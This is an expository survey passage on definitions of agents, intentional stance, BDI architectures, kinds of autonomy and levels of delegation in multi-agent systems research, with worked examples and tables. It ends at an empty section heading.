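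Whether a bold agent beats a cautious one depends on how long planning takes. This is easy to calculate in a simpler world than Pollack's, where every hole is ten steps away, a replacement at the same distance is always available, and a hole has a fixed chance of vanishing in the time it takes to make one step. The bold agent plans once and walks all ten steps. The cautious agent plans again before every step and switches to another hole as soon as it finds its own has gone. The table shows the average number of holes each would fill in the time it takes to walk 1,000 steps.

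| Time to plan | Slow world (0.1% chance): bold | Slow world: cautious | Fast world (10% chance): bold | Fast world: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.5 | 34.9 | 53.5 |
| A tenth of a step | 98.0 | 90.4 | 34.2 | 45.5 |
| One step | 89.9 | 49.5 | 28.5 | 13.1 |

If planning takes no time, the cautious agent does better in both worlds, but only narrowly in the slowly changing one. If planning takes as long as walking a step, the cautious agent spends half its time planning and does worse in both. If planning takes a tenth as long as a step, the bold agent does better in the slowly changing world and the cautious agent does better in the fast-changing one. The choice of agent therefore depends on how long planning takes and how fast the world changes.

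Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide while it is running whether to deliberate or act. Before each step, the agent estimates how much deliberating first would improve its next action, then subtracts the value lost to the delay. It deliberates if the result is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan. If the next planned action is worth 5 and deliberation would probably find one worth 8, the agent should deliberate when the loss from the delay is 2, but not when it is 4.

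Schut and Wooldridge report that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in the Tileworld. However, they assume that it knows the probabilities of changes in its environment and that these probabilities stay constant, an advantage that real agents may lack. They acknowledge that this assumption may be very demanding.

### A thermostat, a mail watcher and a transistor

Jennings and colleagues test their definition on a thermostat and on xbiff, a small Unix program that displays an icon when email arrives. They accept that both are situated and autonomous but deny that either is an agent, because neither is capable of flexible action. They do not say which part of flexibility is missing. It is unlikely to be responsiveness, since both systems respond promptly to the one kind of change they can detect. It could be social ability, since the thermostat communicates with nobody and xbiff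 only displays an icon, or it could be initiative.

Initiative is hard to identify even in a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat turns on the heating only once the room is too cold. One with a timer might start the heating at half past five so that the room is warm by seven, acting before anything has gone wrong and for the sake of a later result. An observer could reasonably call that goal-directed, although it requires only a clock and a single rule. Attributing the goal to the designer instead of the thermostat requires a criterion other than behaviour.

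Looser definitions admit even simpler devices. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining agents as things that act autonomously (without direct intervention or guidance) and rationally (maximizing performance according to some valuation function). They found that a transistor, essentially the simplest electronic switch, would qualify. If the valuation function awards a point whenever the transistor passes current at a high control voltage or blocks it at a low one, a working transistor earns every point without guidance.

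The trouble is that someone can write a valuation function to fit whatever a device already does. Wooldridge and Jennings also worried about the notion of action, because the same event fits many descriptions. When Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Ferdinand in 1914, one could describe his act as pulling a trigger, firing a gun, killing the archduke or starting a world war.

One option was to reserve the word "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps reason explicitly. This would exclude transistors and thermostats, but Wooldridge and Jennings rejected it because it would also exclude Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressively by AI standards without symbols or explicit reasoning. The four properties exclude the transistor without requiring an agent to use symbols. A transistor sends no messages and starts nothing on its own, and the voltage that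 others apply determines its state, so it lacks at least three of the properties. A robot like Brooks's could still qualify, provided that it interacted with other agents.

### Threshold or degree

In their 1995 paper, Wooldridge and Jennings introduce "weak" and "strong" as "two general usages" of the word "agent", the first relatively uncontentious and the second potentially more contentious. A strong agent has the four properties of a weak one and is also conceived or built in mental terms. Wooldridge's slides call the two usages "increasingly strong", but they differ in the number of conditions, not in their position on a scale. The paper doesn't attach a scale to any of the four properties either, and a strong agent doesn't need to be faster, more independent or more enterprising than a weak one.

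Still, some of the vague phrases in the definitions could be replaced with scales. "Some kind of control" could be measured as the share of a system's actions that it can take without approval, and social ability by how many kinds of message it can interpret. Whether a response is "timely" depends on the environment as well as on the agent. Pollack's agents could sometimes complete every task in the slowest Tileworld and almost none in the fastest, so a reactivity score would mean little without the speed at which the world was changing. Pro-activeness would be the hardest to measure, as the thermostat with a timer shows.

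Wooldridge seems to have used flexibility both as the threshold for being an agent at all and as the property that separates intelligent agents from trivial ones. The 1998 paper he co-wrote excludes thermostats and mail watchers from the category of agents. Slides for his textbook call the same two systems "trivial (non-interesting) agents" and reserve the formula about flexible autonomous action for *intelligent* agents.

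If someone turned the four properties into scales, a higher score would not always indicate a better agent. Pollack's least committed agent attended to every change it perceived, so it would probably score highest for reactivity, but it performed worse than the most committed agent at nearly every speed she tried.

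## Strong agency: describing or building agents in mental terms

Wooldridge and Jennings associate the stronger notion of agency mainly with AI researchers. In this notion, a system has the four properties of the weak notion, which don't refer to mental states, and is also "either conceptualised or implemented" using concepts that people more usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

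Describing an agent in mental terms and building it in mental terms are separate conditions, and one can hold without the other. Someone who thinks of a thermostat as wanting a warm room is describing it in mental terms, whereas a program that stores a list of intentions and consults it before acting is built in them. In 1997, Jeffrey Bradshaw similarly distinguished agency that an observer ascribes to a system from agency as a list of attributes that designers give it. Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, keeps only the condition about how the agent is built. On his reading, a strong agent's program must represent the mental concepts explicitly, so checking for strong agency requires inspecting the program, whereas weak agency requires only observable properties. He is not quite right about weak agency, because its definition of autonomy includes control over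 internal state, which an outsider can't see.

### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways a human player might predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the player traces the electricity through the machine using the laws of nature, which would work in principle but involves far too many variables. From the *design stance*, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as intended. From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the computer has certain information, such as the positions of the pieces, and certain goals, such as checkmate, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope was to treat the machine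 like an intelligent opponent.

The intentional stance is also the riskiest of the three stances. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, but an intentional-stance prediction can fail even when every part works as designed. For example, a chess program that undervalues its knights will not always find the rational move.

An *intentional system* is anything whose behaviour someone can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In 1971 Dennett did not claim that such a system really has beliefs, and he held that it is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. According to McCarthy's notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1988), he later claimed that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a true believer.

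In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett applies the definition even to a potted ivy, which we can predict will grow around a corner because it "seeks" the light. He would rather accept some plants as very low-grade intentional systems than draw a line above which intentional descriptions become objectively true.

### From a light switch to a definition

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it.

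McCarthy ascribes to a thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The ascription is legitimate because the beliefs come from observation, do not contradict one another, and lead to actions that serve the goal. He prefers to ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour, so he ascribes none to a stone, and none to the thermostat about who won the battle of Waterloo. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. They are slightly more useful for discussing thermostats in general, because models that measure temperature by different mechanisms can share the same beliefs.

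Shoham makes the same point with a light switch. One can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Flicking the switch is how we tell it what we want. This description fits everything the switch does, but it "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical description.

Wooldridge and Jennings turn this contrast into a definition of an agent. Their argument has six steps:

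1. An agent must at least appear to have beliefs, desires and similar states.
2. People can consistently describe almost anything in those terms, including very simple automata, so consistency alone excludes nothing.
3. A light switch has a simpler mechanical description, which makes the mental one pointless.
4. A mechanical description of a very complex system may be impractical even if it is complete. Nobody explains why a menu appears after a mouse click by going through the computer's full technical specification.
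5. Shardlow searched the literature of cognitive science for anything further that all agents have in common, and found no unified account of it.
6. An agent is therefore a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

The fifth step is the weakest. Shardlow allowed that there might be "something more to an agent", and his failure to find a unified account of it is only modest evidence that beliefs and desires are enough. Wooldridge and Jennings also treat "most conveniently described" and "simplest" as equivalent. Convenience depends on who is describing, but one could try to measure simplicity, for example by counting the rules needed to predict the same behaviour.

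### Does agency depend on what the observer knows?

If a system is an agent whenever it is convenient to describe it in mental terms, it can stop being one when an observer learns how it works, even though the system has not changed. Shoham mentions that children of about four to six say that clouds move because they follow us. Clouds would be agents for such a child until she learned about wind.

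McCarthy replies with six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even if we have its complete listing and could work out everything it does by simulation. We usually can't observe the program's current state directly, the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and a finite number of simulations can't establish some general statements about its behaviour. The beliefs may also be easier to understand than the listing, closer to what the designer had in mind, and better for expressing how one program differs from another.

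His example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If the system doesn't run someone's program, an engineer might suppose it believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. The engineer can often test these hypotheses with little knowledge of the code.

The reply answers the charge that we use mental descriptions only because we don't know the mechanism. But agency still depends on the observer, because McCarthy's reasons all come from limits on our ability to acquire and use knowledge. An observer who could run any simulation instantly would have little need to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals. On this view, what counts as an agent depends on what people can work out in practice, though that varies less from person to person than what they happen to know.

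Shoham describes a definition of knowledge from distributed computing research that avoids this problem. A processor *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the processor's own state is the same as it is now. Suppose computer A sends a file to computer B, B sends back a receipt, and either message may get lost. Once A has the receipt, it knows that B has the file, because A could not otherwise be in that state. B does not know whether A knows this, because B's state is the same whether or not the receipt arrived. Anyone who applies the definition to this exchange will get the same answers. However, the definition applies just as well to very simple devices, so it can't distinguish agents from other systems.

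### Beliefs about beliefs

Dennett grades intentional systems by order, with no upper limit. Beyond plain beliefs and desires, each added layer of mental states about mental states, whether the system's own or another's, raises the system by one order. For example, "B does not know whether A knows" describes knowledge about knowledge.

Dennett places an animal on this ladder by ascribing the lowest order that accounts for its behaviour. One of his correspondents, Peter Ashley, was sitting in the only chair his dog was allowed to sleep in. The dog whimpered without success, then went to the front door and scratched at it. When Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seemed to want him to believe that she wanted to go out, which would be a third-order desire. But if scratching was how she usually got the door opened, she only had to believe that scratching makes Ashley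 walk to the door. Dennett would have found the third-order explanation harder to avoid if she had tried something new, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously.

The dog's order thus depends on the best available explanation of what she did, so it can change as we learn more about her habits. Dennett's rule would probably put the two computers below the first order, because a few rules for sending files and receipts explain everything they do. In 1979, McCarthy thought that machines rarely had beliefs about beliefs, but that some would need them. For example, a program that plans trips has to work out what travel agents and airline computers know.

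### One cycle of a BDI agent

The strong notion also covers building agents with mental states as explicit parts of the program. A BDI agent stores explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and updates them as it runs. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the philosopher Michael Bratman for the theory of intention behind much of this work. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack designed IRMA, an architecture that stores all three kinds of state and a library of plans. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a logic with belief, desire and intention as its basic terms.

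A hospital courier robot illustrates the cycle. It is at the pharmacy at 14:00, and it has standing desires to make deliveries and keep its battery charged.

1. *Revise beliefs.* A nurse sends a message that ward 3 needs a medicine by 14:20, and the robot adds this to its beliefs.
2. *Generate options.* Its plan library offers delivery by lift, which takes 5 minutes, delivery by ramp, which takes 14, and recharging, which takes 30.
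3. *Commit.* The robot cannot recharge first and still arrive on time. It compares the options, chooses delivery by lift, and stores this as an intention.
4. *Act.* It sets off for the lift. On the way, the kitchen asks it to spend 20 minutes collecting trays. The robot filters out this request without weighing its merits, because it conflicts with the intention.
5. *Reconsider.* At 14:02 it finds that the lift is out of order. It keeps the goal but changes the plan, and takes the ramp, which is 12 minutes from there to the ward. It should arrive at 14:14.

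Unlike a strong desire, an intention therefore gives the robot a problem to solve, rules out conflicting options, and persists when a plan fails. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's formal theory of this persistence, an agent may drop a *persistent goal* only if it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. If the nurse reports that a colleague has brought the medicine, the robot can stop. The robot also doesn't have to intend every result it expects. It may expect climbing the ramp to drain the battery, but if the battery stayed full, the robot would not look for another way to drain it.

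The logics describe an idealized agent. Many represent belief by the set of possible worlds that the agent hasn't ruled out, which implies that it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. No robot can meet this requirement exactly. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that an agent that knew the basic axioms of arithmetic would also have to know Fermat's last theorem.

### Agent-oriented programming

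Shoham chose different mental states for his agent-oriented programming. His agents have beliefs, capabilities and obligations to other agents, but no desires or other motives. A decision is an obligation to oneself. In his first language, AGENT-0, an agent regularly reads its messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and then carries out any commitments that have fallen due. The programmer mainly writes rules for making new commitments, such as "if a friend asks for an action, commit to it". AGENT-0 agents cannot plan, and they believe everything other agents tell them. They also cannot store beliefs about other agents' beliefs, although Shoham's full logic allows these.

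Shoham set three requirements to stop programmers from attaching mental labels to arbitrary components. The mental state should have a precise theory that roughly matches the ordinary meaning of the word, the component should obey that theory, and the theory should be of real use in analysing or designing the machine. AGENT-0 does have different rules for beliefs and commitments. A new fact replaces any belief it contradicts, while a commitment lapses if the agent that requested it withdraws the request or the agent that made it can no longer carry it out.

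### A higher grade or a different claim?

Strong agency ranks above weak agency on a checklist because it adds one condition, that the agent is described or built in mental terms. But an agent can be described in mental terms without being built that way.

Chess programmers have built tables that list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. A program that looks up moves in such a table is a simple reflex agent with no stored beliefs or goals, yet an opponent can best predict it by asking what a rational player would do. A doorbell program written in AGENT-0 is the opposite case. When a sensor detects a button press, the program stores this as a belief and commits to ringing the bell. It has explicit mental states, but anyone can predict it just by knowing that pressing the button rings the bell.

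| System | Are mental terms the best way to predict it? | Does its program store mental states? |
|---|---|---|
| Light switch | No | No |
| Chess table | Yes | No |
| Doorbell in AGENT-0 | No | Yes |
| Courier robot | Yes | Yes |

Only the courier robot is plausibly a weak agent, so satisfying either half of the extra condition does not guarantee the four weak properties. Nor do the four properties guarantee the extra condition. A meeting scheduler written in ordinary code could have all four and still be simple enough to predict from its rules. Rewriting it in AGENT-0 would make it a strong agent without changing what it does. Strong agency is therefore better understood as a claim about how people describe a system or how programmers organize it than as a further degree of the same abilities.

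### Beliefs and intentions in language-model agents

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, groups agents built on large language models with older designs, including BDI agents. He cites Dennett's stance as a philosophical basis for calling programs agents even if they have no literal desires. In his diagram of an agent, he puts the techniques for choosing actions between perception and action, and lists both planning and language models among them.

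Botti also writes that an agentic system, in the strict sense, can act "autonomously with intention". That goes further than Dennett's 1971 paper, which supports ascribing intentions to a system to predict its behavior but leaves open whether the system really has any.

Shoham's requirements support a more sceptical view. A language-model agent may keep a written list of goals, which the surrounding software feeds back to the model at every step. The list resembles IRMA's store of intentions, but calling it one doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, delete finished items or reject conflicting requests. In AGENT-0, the interpreter enforces the rules for commitments, so renaming the databases would change nothing. A language model reads labels as text, so swapping "beliefs" and "intentions" might well change what it does, but that would only show that the words influence it. A better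 test would be to tell the agent halfway through a task that someone else has already finished it, and see whether it stops.

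## Autonomy from the user, from the designer and in choosing goals

Weak and strong agency both require autonomy, which for Wooldridge and Jennings mainly means acting without direct intervention from people or other agents. Some other researchers of the same decade used the word to mean that a system's behaviour comes from its own experience rather than from what its designer built in, and others used it to mean that a system sets its own goals. A system can have any one of these three kinds of autonomy without the other two.

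### Independence from the user

A system is independent of its user, for a given task and period, to the extent that it acts without anyone directing, approving or correcting what it does. Only actual intervention counts, so a clock that runs untouched for months is independent of its owner during that time, even though the owner could move the hands at any moment. Wooldridge and Jennings also require that an agent have some control over its actions. This condition is harder for the clock to meet, because it can't stop its owner from moving the hands.

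Defining autonomy as independence from the user is also too narrow for systems in which many programs work together, since a program may be far removed from the nearest human. Researchers on such systems therefore extended the definition to independence from any other agent, and this broader idea became central to the theory of delegation.

### Independence from the designer

Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. An agent has no such autonomy if it relies so fully on built-in knowledge that it can ignore its percepts, like their example of a clock built to reset itself for its owner's trip to Australia. In a 1995 footnote, they call this meaning stronger than "not under the immediate control of a human". But neither meaning includes the other, because the clock is under nobody's immediate control, while a program can learn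 a great deal even if a person approves its every action.

The dung beetle shows how relying on built-in knowledge can fail. After digging a nest and laying its eggs, the beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the motions of plugging it anyway. Nobody controls the beetle, but evolution has built in the assumption that the ball will still be there. Russell and Norvig recommend giving an agent some initial knowledge and an ability to learn, rather than complete autonomy from the start, because an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge would have to act at random.

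It is less clear what it takes for experience to "determine" behaviour. A thermostat's temperature readings determine whether the heating is on, so on a loose interpretation it has some autonomy. Russell and Norvig's discussion of table-driven agents suggests a stricter interpretation. Such an agent uses every percept it has received, yet they say it has "no autonomy at all" because its designer worked out the best actions in advance. They grant that a learning mechanism would give it some autonomy, although it would take forever to learn the right table entries. On this stricter interpretation, experience must change how the agent responds, not just select among prepared responses.

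This reading has the awkward consequence that two agents can behave identically for a limited number of steps and still differ completely in autonomy, because a lookup table can copy a learning program for that long.

### Independence in goals

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. They wrote their definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory, and arranged them in a hierarchy:

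- An *entity* is anything at all, before anyone has classified it.
- An *object* is an entity with a set of attributes, which are its perceivable features, and a set of actions it is capable of.
- An *agent* is an object together with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent together with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

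The 1995 paper describes three tiers and uses "entity" only as a general term for all of them. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe later count "entity" as a fourth tier in *Autonomy*.

An agent in this sense need not be intelligent or perceive anything. A coffee cup is an object that can contain liquid and support things. When someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and the same is true if someone turns it upside down to hold papers in place. If it sits on a table and serves nobody's purpose, it is just an object again. Observers can disagree about its status. For example, a waiter who finds a half-full cup of lemon tea has to judge whether it still serves a customer before he takes it away.

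The cup gets its goal from a person, and a program may get its goal from another program. If every agent got its goals from some other agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with agents that generate their own goals from motivations. Greed, for example, is a motivation that doesn't describe any particular state of the world, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank, which does.

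Their main example is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (maintaining power levels) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally the robot generates goals to attach tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace these with a goal to recharge, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate a goal to pause. A robot that rivets panels only because someone gave it that goal is an agent, but not an autonomous one.

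The tyre robot needs no one to supply its goals while it runs, but its designer chose all three motivations and defined achievement in terms of tyres. The robot could qualify as autonomous without learning anything. The 1995 paper also does not specify how motivations produce goals. In the later account, each motivation has a strength that may change. The agent retrieves goals from a stored repository according to how much they would help satisfy its motivations, so "generating" a goal can mean little more than selecting one from a list.

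Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, had already argued that an agent can be autonomous by choosing among goals it already has. They wanted to explain why most people see a dog as intelligent but not a chess computer that can beat almost everyone. They assumed that both are deterministic, so unpredictability could not explain the difference. In a deterministic system, they reasoned, a goal that was not there at the start must come from outside or arise as a subgoal of an existing one. But someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if both goals existed beforehand. The chess computer constantly chooses among subgoals, but it never has to choose among top-level goals because its only one is to win at chess.

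Covrigaru and Lindsay examine five contrasts between types of goal and conclude that an autonomous system needs several top-level goals, some of them *homeostatic*, meaning that the system has to keep a condition true indefinitely. A maid who must always keep clean dishes in the cabinets has a homeostatic goal, whereas a child asked to wash the dishes in the sink has an achievable one, which ends when they are clean. They find two of the contrasts irrelevant to autonomy: whether a goal is built in or acquired later, and whether it originates inside or outside the system. The Unix operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a process, and a random generator could produce goals internally, but neither would make a system autonomous.

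They also treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends partly on the observer. Their ten criteria include selecting one's own top-level tasks, surviving in a varying environment and paying selective attention to stimuli. Two others are that the system needs no outside agent to fully control any of its actions and no further programming once it is running, although it may learn. The list thus combines independence in choosing goals with independence from the user and, to some extent, from the designer.

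Luck and d'Inverno replied that a system either has autonomy or lacks it. They also objected that Covrigaru and Lindsay, in denying that a rock is autonomous, overlook the possibility that it is an agent. Luck and d'Inverno count a rock as an agent when someone uses it to hammer in tent pegs.

The two accounts agree about the tyre robot but disagree about some other machines. A robot whose only motivation is to keep its battery charged fully meets Luck and d'Inverno's definition, but Covrigaru and Lindsay would credit it with little autonomy because it has no other goal to choose. A robot that switches between two built-in tasks by a fixed rule, with no stored motivations, would rate higher on Covrigaru and Lindsay's account than on Luck and d'Inverno's.

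### Measuring a share of the decision

K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin proposed a numerical measure of autonomy in 1999. As Luck and colleagues summarize it, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that shares decisions has less in proportion to the number of agents involved, and one that takes no part in them has none. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) defines an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal more exactly, as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent.

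They distinguish three ways to intervene: changing the agent's environment, influencing its beliefs by giving it information, and taking part in its decisions. Only the third reduces the agent's autonomy on this measure. Someone who parks a van across a delivery robot's path changes what the robot will do but doesn't help choose the new route. In slides with the same title, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) place decision-making arrangements on a scale from 0 (the agent obeys commands) through consensus to 1 (it plans alone). They describe each arrangement by three sets: the agents that decide, the goals they decide about, and the agents that carry out the resulting subgoals.

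Suppose a warehouse robot has three goals, and that an agent which is one of *n* equal decision-makers gets a score of 1/*n*.

| Goal | Who decides how to pursue it | Robot's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its battery charged | The robot alone | 1 |
| Keep the aisles clear | The robot and three others | 0.25 |
| Deliver parcels | A human supervisor | 0 |

The average is about 0.42, but it doesn't describe how the robot pursues any of these goals. Barber and Martin avoid this problem by grading each goal separately. They think people who argue over whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which goal matters most, since the thermostat keeps the temperature within a range by itself but doesn't choose its own set point.

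Counting the decision-makers works only if they have equal influence. If the four warehouse robots decide by majority vote, and one has four votes while the others have one each, that robot effectively decides alone, but its score is still 0.25. Its share of the votes, 4/7, would also be too low. A better measure would be how often each agent's vote could change the outcome.

The measure covers how an agent pursues a goal, not whether the agent chose it. A robot that receives a destination from its user and plans the whole route alone can still score 1 for reaching it.

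### Four systems in three different orders

Four invented systems illustrate the differences between these meanings. The first is an ordinary clock that runs until its battery is flat. The second is a spacecraft behind a planet, out of radio contact. It is working through commands that mission planners sent earlier, while a star sensor and fixed rules keep it pointing the right way. The third is a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections, but the user approves every deletion. The fourth is an office robot that sets its own tasks from a fixed set of motivations. It doesn't learn, and it has to ask people to open doors.

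| System | Independence from the user | Independence from the designer | Independence in goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | High | None | None |
| Spacecraft | High | None | None |
| Spam filter | Low | High | None |
| Office robot | Medium | None | High |

The second column uses the strict reading of Russell and Norvig's definition. On the loose reading, the spacecraft and the robot would get some credit, because what they sense affects what they do. Either way, the clock and the spacecraft rank first for independence from the user, the robot for independence in choosing goals, and the filter, which is last on another measure, for independence from the designer.

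If "high" scores 2 points, "medium" 1 and anything less 0, the clock, the spacecraft and the filter each total 2, and the robot totals 3. The totals alone don't show which of the three tied systems acts without approval, or which will adapt if its circumstances change. Luck and colleagues mention a 2001 proposal by Brainov and Hexmoor that separately measures autonomy from the user, from the environment and from the group.

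The spacecraft is also hard to score on Barber and Martin's measure. If the planners' earlier decisions count as intervention, the spacecraft only carries out those decisions and scores 0, even though nobody can reach it. It scores 1 if the stored commands count as its own program, because nobody else then takes part, yet the commands and the resulting behaviour are the same. Losing radio contact stops the planners from changing their decisions but doesn't mean the spacecraft made them.

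### Is one meaning basic?

Several of these researchers thought their own meaning of autonomy was the fundamental one. Barber and Martin call freedom from intervention in decisions the "primary dimension" of autonomy. Covrigaru and Lindsay suggest that independence may be the core of the intuitive concept, although they explain it mostly through goals and selective attention.

Luck and colleagues trace "autonomy" to the Greek for self-law or self-government, which they take to presuppose the ability to generate one's own rules, or in their terms, goals. They consider independence a useful practical approximation of autonomy, with the advantage that it comes in degrees. But an agent can depend on others to achieve a goal without losing its autonomy. It can even choose to submit to someone else's authority when that serves its interests, as people do when they defer to an expert.

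This argument shows that independence and goal generation are different, since the office robot still sets its own tasks while it waits for someone to open a door. It is less convincing as a reason to treat goal generation as basic, because the origin of a word doesn't settle how engineers should use it. Independence is also a poor approximation in the cases above, because the clock and the spacecraft are more independent than the only system that generates goals.

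Luck and colleagues say it matters little what anyone calls autonomy as long as systems are as robust and flexible as people want. They also warn that the ability to generate goals could be very dangerous in a system that controls tanks or missiles, and that safety-critical systems may be better off with other forms of control.

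## Delegation and autonomy among agents

Under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, a robot that works only on goals other agents give it is not autonomous. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) were interested in such agents because an agent working on another's goal may still have a great deal to decide. They argued that the notion of autonomy should be based on the different kinds and levels of delegation.

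In their theory, autonomy is a relation between three things: agent *x* is autonomous from *y* about *z*. When *y* is another agent, the relation is social autonomy. A travel-booking program may be autonomous from its user about which airline to choose but not about how much to spend, and it depends on the airline to issue the ticket whatever its user allows. How autonomous the program is therefore depends on *y* and *z*.

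In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, which a booking program lacks if it has to ask for a card number before it can pay. The other is how much the agent may decide. An agent with *executive* autonomy may only carry out a plan it is given, one with *planning* autonomy may choose its own plan for a given goal, and one with *goal* autonomy may have goals of its own. They leave goal autonomy aside and ask how much an agent can decide while working for another agent.

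### From exploiting to contracting

In delegation, an agent A (the client) needs or likes something another agent B (the contractor) can do, and includes it in its own plan. A delegates a task, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is its intended result. Falcone and Castelfranchi write this as Delegates(A, B, τ). They pair the two because delegating an action always means delegating some result of it, and delegating a result always means delegating at least one action that produces it, even if the client doesn't know which.

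Adoption, written Adopts(B, A, τ), is the counterpart of delegation. B adopts A's goal when B has the goal because A has it, and B keeps it only as long as A does. For example, a program that has adopted a client's goal of booking a flight drops it once the client no longer wants to travel. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* treats delegation and adoption as the basic components of commitments and contracts.

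B does not have to adopt anything for A to delegate, however. In *weak* delegation, A simply exploits what B is going to do anyway. It requires six conditions:

1. Achieving τ is a goal of A.
2. A believes that B has the power to achieve τ.
3. A believes that B will achieve τ in time (and, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions, that B intends to).
4. A prefers to achieve τ through B.
5. A has the goal of achieving τ through B.
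6. As long as condition 5 holds, A has the goal of not achieving τ itself.

Suppose a reporting program needs yesterday's sales figures, which an archiving program copies to a shared folder every night for an unrelated purpose. If the reporting program waits for the copy, it has weakly delegated the copying. The archiving program doesn't know this and need not have beliefs at all, because every condition describes the client's state of mind. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the first four conditions the client's trust in the contractor and the last two its decision to rely on the contractor. The distinction is useful because a client can trust a contractor and still do the work itself.

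In weak delegation, A neither asks B to act nor influences B. In *mild* delegation, A still doesn't ask, but influences B by creating conditions in which B will do what A needs. If the archiving program runs whenever the disk is nearly full, the reporting program could trigger it by filling the disk with a large temporary file.

*Strong* delegation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call strict, requires a request or order from A and B's acceptance. After the agreement, B is committed to A and intends to achieve τ for A. A and B also mutually believe the conditions of the contract, so each believes them, believes that the other does, and so on. Unlike in weak delegation, A has to believe beforehand only that B can do the task, because the agreement itself gives A a reason to expect that B will.

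These grades affect B's freedom to stop. In the weak case, the archiving program can change its schedule without breaking any commitment. In the mild case, it has still made no commitment, although the reporting program has some influence over when it runs. In the strong case, B is committed to giving the client the figures. B's freedom to decide how to produce them is a separate matter, because a contract can specify every step or none.

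*Delegation as a communicative act* uses the word more narrowly, for something one agent does by addressing another, so its essential conditions are those for a successful speech act, such as an order or a promise. On this view, the reporting program has delegated nothing until it sends a message. This is closer to ordinary usage, since few people would say they had delegated a task to someone they never asked to do it. But the broad definition also covers cases designers need to know about, where one program's plan depends on another's behaviour and the second program has received no message about it.

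### How much the request leaves open

Castelfranchi and Falcone also classify delegation by how fully the client specifies the task, whether the contractor may pass it on, and who checks the work. In *closed* delegation, the client specifies the whole task and expects the contractor only to execute it. In *open* delegation, the client specifies only part of the task, or only the result, and the contractor has to work out the rest. There can be any number of levels between the two.

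| Request to a booking agent | What the agent decides |
|---|---|
| "Book seat 12A on Tuesday's 9:00 flight to Paris, now" | Almost nothing |
| "Book me a morning flight to Paris on Tuesday" | The flight, seat and fare |
| "Get me to Tuesday's meeting in Paris" | Also whether to fly at all |
| "Book the 9:00 flight when the time seems right" | When to act |

The last request is open in a different way from the two before it, because it specifies the action but not when to take it. If the client instead asks the agent to book once the fare drops below €150, both the action and the condition are definite. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that this is not open delegation, but add in a footnote that the contractor still has some discretion, since testing a condition can itself be complicated. Monitoring fares on 20 websites is a good example.

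They define B's *discretion* as the decisions about τ that the client has delegated to it. Even the first request in the table leaves B a little discretion, because an agent has to monitor its actions and adapt them, for instance if the airline's website stops responding during payment. Completely closed delegation to an autonomous agent is therefore a limiting case.

Clients often leave tasks open because the details depend on local facts that will be known only later, though sometimes the reason is laziness or lack of skill. When several contractors each get one part of a plan and may choose how to do it, nobody may know the full plan, since the contractors don't know each other's parts and the client doesn't know how they carry them out.

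The client can also choose whether to check the booking itself, leave that to the contractor, ask a third agent, or have no one check. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that a contractor is more autonomous from a client about a task the less the client specifies, the more decisions the client delegates, and the more checking the client gives up or leaves to the contractor. They propose no formula for combining the three, so a contractor that may choose any flight but must show each booking to the client can't be ranked against one that must book a particular flight but checks its own work.

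### A flight to a meeting that has moved

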